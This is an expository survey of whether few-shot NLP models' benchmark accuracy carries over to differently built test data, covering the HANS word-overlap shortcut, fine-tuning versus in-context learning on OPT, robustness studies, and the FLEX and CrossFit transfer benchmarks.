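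## Whether few-shot accuracy carries over to differently built test data

A model that has learned entailment from 32 RTE examples should also cope with entailment items from other sources. An RTE score can't show whether it does, because there are three kinds of generalisation and the score measures only one:

- **New items from the same dataset.** The model trains on 32 RTE items and answers other RTE items.
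- **The same task in other data.** The model trains on RTE items and answers entailment items that other people wrote, from other texts or for another purpose.
- **A new task.** The model uses what it learned from some tasks to learn a different one better or faster.

FewGLUE and similar benchmarks test only generalisation to new items from the same dataset. Their training and test items therefore usually come from the same kinds of text and from annotators with the same instructions. An accidental pattern that predicts the label in the training items will probably also predict it in the test items and raise the score. Repeating the draw or adding test items from the same dataset doesn't remove this effect. WSC is a partial exception because some of its test items come from different sources than its training items.

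### The overlap shortcut

The best-known accidental pattern in entailment data is word overlap. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. A model can therefore do well on such items by checking for shared words and ignoring their order. In this invented pair, the hypothesis is "The pilot warned the captain" both times:

- "The captain was warned by the pilot" entails it.
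- "The pilot was warned by the captain" does not.

The two premises contain the same words, so a model that relies on overlap answers "entailment" to both.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from such items in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It covers three versions of the shortcut. In the broadest, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In the second, it copies an unbroken run of words, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the third, it copies a complete clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". For each version, a program filled in five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 items per template. Always answering "entailment" therefore scores exactly 50%.

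McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models did well on MNLI's own test items and got nearly all the entailed HANS items right. On the non-entailed HANS items, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, and BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

Training on MNLI does little to discourage a model from predicting entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of the training items with this full overlap, 2,158 are labeled entailment and only 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can use that difference as another shortcut to classify them correctly.

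HANS is a narrow test. A high score shows that a model avoids this particular shortcut, but not that it understands entailment in general.

### More examples, more reliance on overlap

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, examined whether few-shot models use the shortcut too. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with a pattern like PET's, using 16 to 512 examples per label and five draws of each size. MNLI has three labels, so the smallest training sets had 48 examples. These are median accuracies:

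| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pattern, no examples | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Pattern, 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| New classification layer, 512 examples per label | 81.4 | 52.6 |

During training, the MNLI score rose steadily, by 33 points in total, while the HANS score fell by 8. On the HANS items whose hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, accuracy reached 100% when the correct answer was entailment and fell below 10% when it wasn't.

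Accuracy on the non-entailed items began to fall with small training sets. With 32 examples per label, it dropped early in training and then levelled off, even with many more passes through the data. Utama and colleagues conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of training steps.

The model needs surprisingly few examples to learn to associate overlap between premise and hypothesis with entailment. About one in 60 of MNLI's entailment examples has full overlap, so a draw of 512 of them contains eight or nine. The 1,024 examples with other labels contain about one counterexample. The model probably also learns from partial overlap, which is much more common.

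Utama and colleagues' remedy treats the problem as forgetting. RoBERTa made some use of word order before fine-tuning, so they penalise changes to its weights:

loss = α × (loss on the examples) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢ* is its value before fine-tuning. The penalty quadruples when a weight moves twice as far from θᵢ*. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α rises during training so that the examples count for more towards the end.

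The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It worked less well for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. On a test set of reordered questions, fine-tuning had lowered F1 from 51.8 to 29.6, and the penalty raised it only to 37.1. Freezing 18 of RoBERTa's layers helped slightly more than the penalty on HANS, but it lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points compared with ordinary training.

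Even before fine-tuning, the model scores 62.6% on HANS, only 12.6 points better than always answering "entailment". The experiment shows that fine-tuning can damage an ability, but the ability was already weak.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning at equal size

Several researchers had compared very large models that learned in context with much smaller fine-tuned ones, and concluded that in-context learning carries over better to new data. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used the same models for both methods. It tested seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models similar to GPT-3, from 125 million to 30 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model learned from 16 examples of either RTE or MNLI without its neutral items, over ten draws, because 32 random RTE examples don't fit into OPT's input. The models were then tested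 on the part of HANS where the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order.

In-context learning with most of the smaller models scored close to 50% on HANS, which is chance level. With the largest model, it averaged 61.7% on RTE and 60.5% on HANS. That drop is small, but accuracy on RTE was only about 12 points above chance to begin with.

Results varied widely between draws. With MNLI examples, the largest model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS. Its best draw reached 72.3% on HANS, but only four of the ten draws did well. A single draw could therefore have suggested either that in-context learning carries over or that it does not.

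Fine-tuning did better on HANS at some sizes, but the size of its lead depends on how the researchers chose the checkpoint, the saved version of the model from a particular point in training. The table shows fine-tuning's average HANS score minus that of in-context learning, in points:

| Weights | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on RTE | RTE examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on MNLI | MNLI examples, checkpoint chosen on HANS |
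|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning beats in-context learning on new data at 30 billion parameters, but this holds only if they use HANS labels to choose which checkpoint to keep. Otherwise, the two methods are about equal at that size. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning leads whether or not they use HANS labels. They found a similar pattern with Pythia, another family of open models.

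Even choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on RTE uses RTE's validation labels, so all the fine-tuning results belong to the tuned setting. When Mosbach and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples, 50 HANS items were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. But someone with only 16 or 32 training examples would need more labels to choose a checkpoint this way than to train the model.

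The experiments also qualify Utama and colleagues' result. With more training data, the smallest OPT models scored higher on the original dataset but stayed low on HANS, while larger models improved on both. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the size of RoBERTa, which has about 350 million weights.

### Whether few examples protect a model

There is a good argument that few-shot accuracy should carry over better than the accuracy of fully trained models. If 2% of a dataset's hypotheses contain "never", and 90% of those are labeled not_entailment, a full training set of 2,490 items has about 50 such hypotheses, enough for a model to learn the pattern. A random draw of 32 has none 52% of the time, and a model trained on such a draw can't learn the pattern from it.

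Small training samples contain misleading patterns by chance. These patterns are no more common in the dataset's own test items than in new test data, so they lower accuracy on both without widening the gap between them.

In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested whether models that learn from fewer examples are also more robust. A model that scores higher on its own dataset usually scores higher on others too, so they counted a method as more robust if it did better on new data at the same accuracy on the original data. To compare models at equal accuracy, they trained BERT on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results.

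Prompt-based fine-tuning was more robust than ordinary fine-tuning on average, but only with small training sets. For entailment, the advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 examples. It also depended on the test data, with no gain for models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another entailment dataset. Models given no training examples were no more robust than those with prompt-based fine-tuning, and sometimes less, which suggests that robustness depends on more than avoiding a dataset's quirks.

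Evidence from other tasks and models is mixed. According to *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), models without task training are more robust at question answering than fine-tuned ones. In *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), large models given four examples in the prompt lost less accuracy on average than fine-tuned models when the examples and test items came from different domains. But the fine-tuned models scored higher than all the few-shot models outside the GPT family, both in the original domain and in new ones. A small loss is weaker evidence of robustness when a model starts near chance, because its accuracy can't fall much further.

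Deliberately altered test items give the argument less support. Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, trained ALBERT on 64 examples per label for six tasks, including RTE. They then tested it on items that others had altered to mislead models, and that people had checked to make sure the labels were still right. Their measure was the relative drop:

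relative drop = (original accuracy − accuracy on altered items) / original accuracy

LM-BFF, which uses a single pattern, had a larger relative drop in accuracy than a model trained on the full data. PET with four patterns and iPET with unlabelled text had smaller drops. More training examples reduced the drop for LM-BFF, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

The relative drop in accuracy can favour weak models. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has a relative drop of 33%, while one that falls from 60% to 45% has a relative drop of only 25%, although it is less accurate on both kinds of item. Ordinary few-shot fine-tuning had a smaller drop than LM-BFF on five of the six tasks, but it also scored lower on the original items.

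### Shortcuts from a handful of examples

Models can pick up shortcuts from very few in-context examples. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that models exploited a shortcut even when it appeared in only one example in the prompt, and that larger models did so more. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, lists word overlap, writing style and the most frequent label among the shortcuts that models take from their examples.

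Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested chat models on MNLI and HANS, with no examples and with three random MNLI examples in the prompt. The HANS columns cover the items that reuse words in any order:

| Model | Examples | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 56.7 | 69.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 61.7 | 93.3 | 38.7 |
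| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 0 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 40.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 3 | 57.8 | 100.0 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 63.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 83.9 | 96.7 | 99.3 |

Three examples raised GPT-3.5's MNLI score by five points but lowered its accuracy on non-entailed HANS items by 45 points. Its accuracy on entailed items rose at the same time, so the model may have become more willing to answer "entailment" rather than learned the shortcut from the examples. If the three MNLI labels are equally common, 78% of random draws of three examples leave out at least one label, and a different draw might have had another effect. With examples, Mistral-7B's accuracy on entailed and non-entailed HANS items combined rose from 75.1% to 84.6%.

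When the three examples included written reasoning and the model had to reason before answering, GPT-3.5 got 75.3% of the non-entailed items right. GPT-4 hardly needed help with these items, though HANS had been public for years and may have been in its training data. But when Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement with a negation to MNLI hypotheses, such as "and green is not red", which doesn't change the right answer, GPT-4's accuracy with three examples fell from 83.9% to 49.7%.

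These models date from 2023 or earlier, and stronger ones may no longer make such mistakes. But the general problem may persist, since the models in de Wynter's 2025 experiments were also sensitive to changes in the distribution of test items.

### Coreference and word sense

There is less evidence on coreference, and most of it concerns models that didn't learn from 32 examples. ALBERT scored much lower on WinoGrande than on the original Winograd sentences. This result and Porada's comparison with pronouns from ordinary texts suggest that a good WSC score may not carry over to differently built test data.

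On word sense, the 2020 few-shot methods did no better than guessing on WiC, so they had no above-chance accuracy to carry over to other test data. Zhou and colleagues' newer models did worse on fine senses than on broad ones. This doesn't show that the models had learned patterns specific to one dataset, because the items with fine senses may be harder or less clear.

### Transfer to new domains and tasks

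FLEX and CrossFit measure transfer differently from HANS. In a HANS experiment, the few training examples come from one dataset and the test items from another. In FLEX and CrossFit, both come from the same dataset, but the model has to learn a different task from those it trained on earlier. These benchmarks therefore measure whether earlier training helps with a new dataset or task, not whether what a model learned from 32 RTE examples works outside RTE.

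Bragg and colleagues distinguish four kinds of transfer in FLEX. In pretraining transfer, the few-shot examples are the first labelled data a model sees after pretraining. In the other three, the model first trains on other labelled data and is then evaluated on new labels from a familiar dataset (class transfer), a familiar task in a new dataset (domain transfer) or a new task (task transfer). The initial labelled data includes MNLI and RTE, and the new datasets for domain transfer include SNLI and SciTail, an entailment dataset about science.

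Their model, UniFew, turns every item into a multiple-choice question. It starts from a model that had already trained on many question-answering datasets, none of which are in FLEX. The few-shot episodes have one to five examples per label, and the scores are average accuracies:

| Test data | No earlier FLEX tasks, no examples | No earlier FLEX tasks, few examples | Earlier FLEX tasks, no examples | Earlier FLEX tasks, few examples |
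|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New labels | 59.5 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 80.2 |
| New domains | 67.9 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 86.8 |
| SNLI only | 52.6 | 55.8 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| SciTail only | 56.4 | 64.9 | 82.6 | 83.6 |
| New tasks | 36.6 | 54.3 | 41.1 | 62.4 |
| **All** | **56.5** | **69.3** | **71.0** | **77.9** |

Training on the earlier tasks raised accuracy on SNLI by 31 points without any SNLI examples, and adding a few examples then lowered it by 2.4 points. The few-shot score of 80.9% on SNLI is therefore a very poor measure of how well the model learns from those examples. The examples may lower accuracy because they are few and unevenly divided between the labels. With 16 examples per label for training and another 16 per label to decide when to stop, the same model reached 84.9%, slightly above its score without examples on the same test.

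The pattern is reversed on new tasks, where training on the earlier tasks alone added only 4.5 points and a few examples added about 21 more. The examples help most when the model has not been trained on labelled data for the task.

Ye, Lin and Ren (2021) extended this to 160 tasks in *CrossFit*. They first trained a model called BART on some of the tasks, then trained it on others using 16 examples per label, or 32 in total for tasks without fixed labels, with a development set of the same size. They drew five training sets per task and measured the relative gain over a BART model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks, so a rise from 50% to 60% counts as a gain of 20%.

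In one experiment, the earlier training covered 57 classification tasks but no entailment. The model then did an average of 17% better when learning eight entailment tasks. It had apparently learned something useful for entailment from tasks that don't involve it. This may have been a general skill, such as comparing texts, or only the habit of answering with a label in the required format.

Across all methods and experiments, about 51% of the results on new tasks improved by more than 5%, 36% stayed about the same and 13% got worse by more than 5%. Earlier training on similar tasks helped about as much as training on different ones. When the new tasks were all classification tasks, training on 45 other classification tasks gave an average gain of 11.7%, compared with 11.9% for 45 tasks of other kinds. These gains are relative, which exaggerates progress on tasks with low scores, since a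 rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain.
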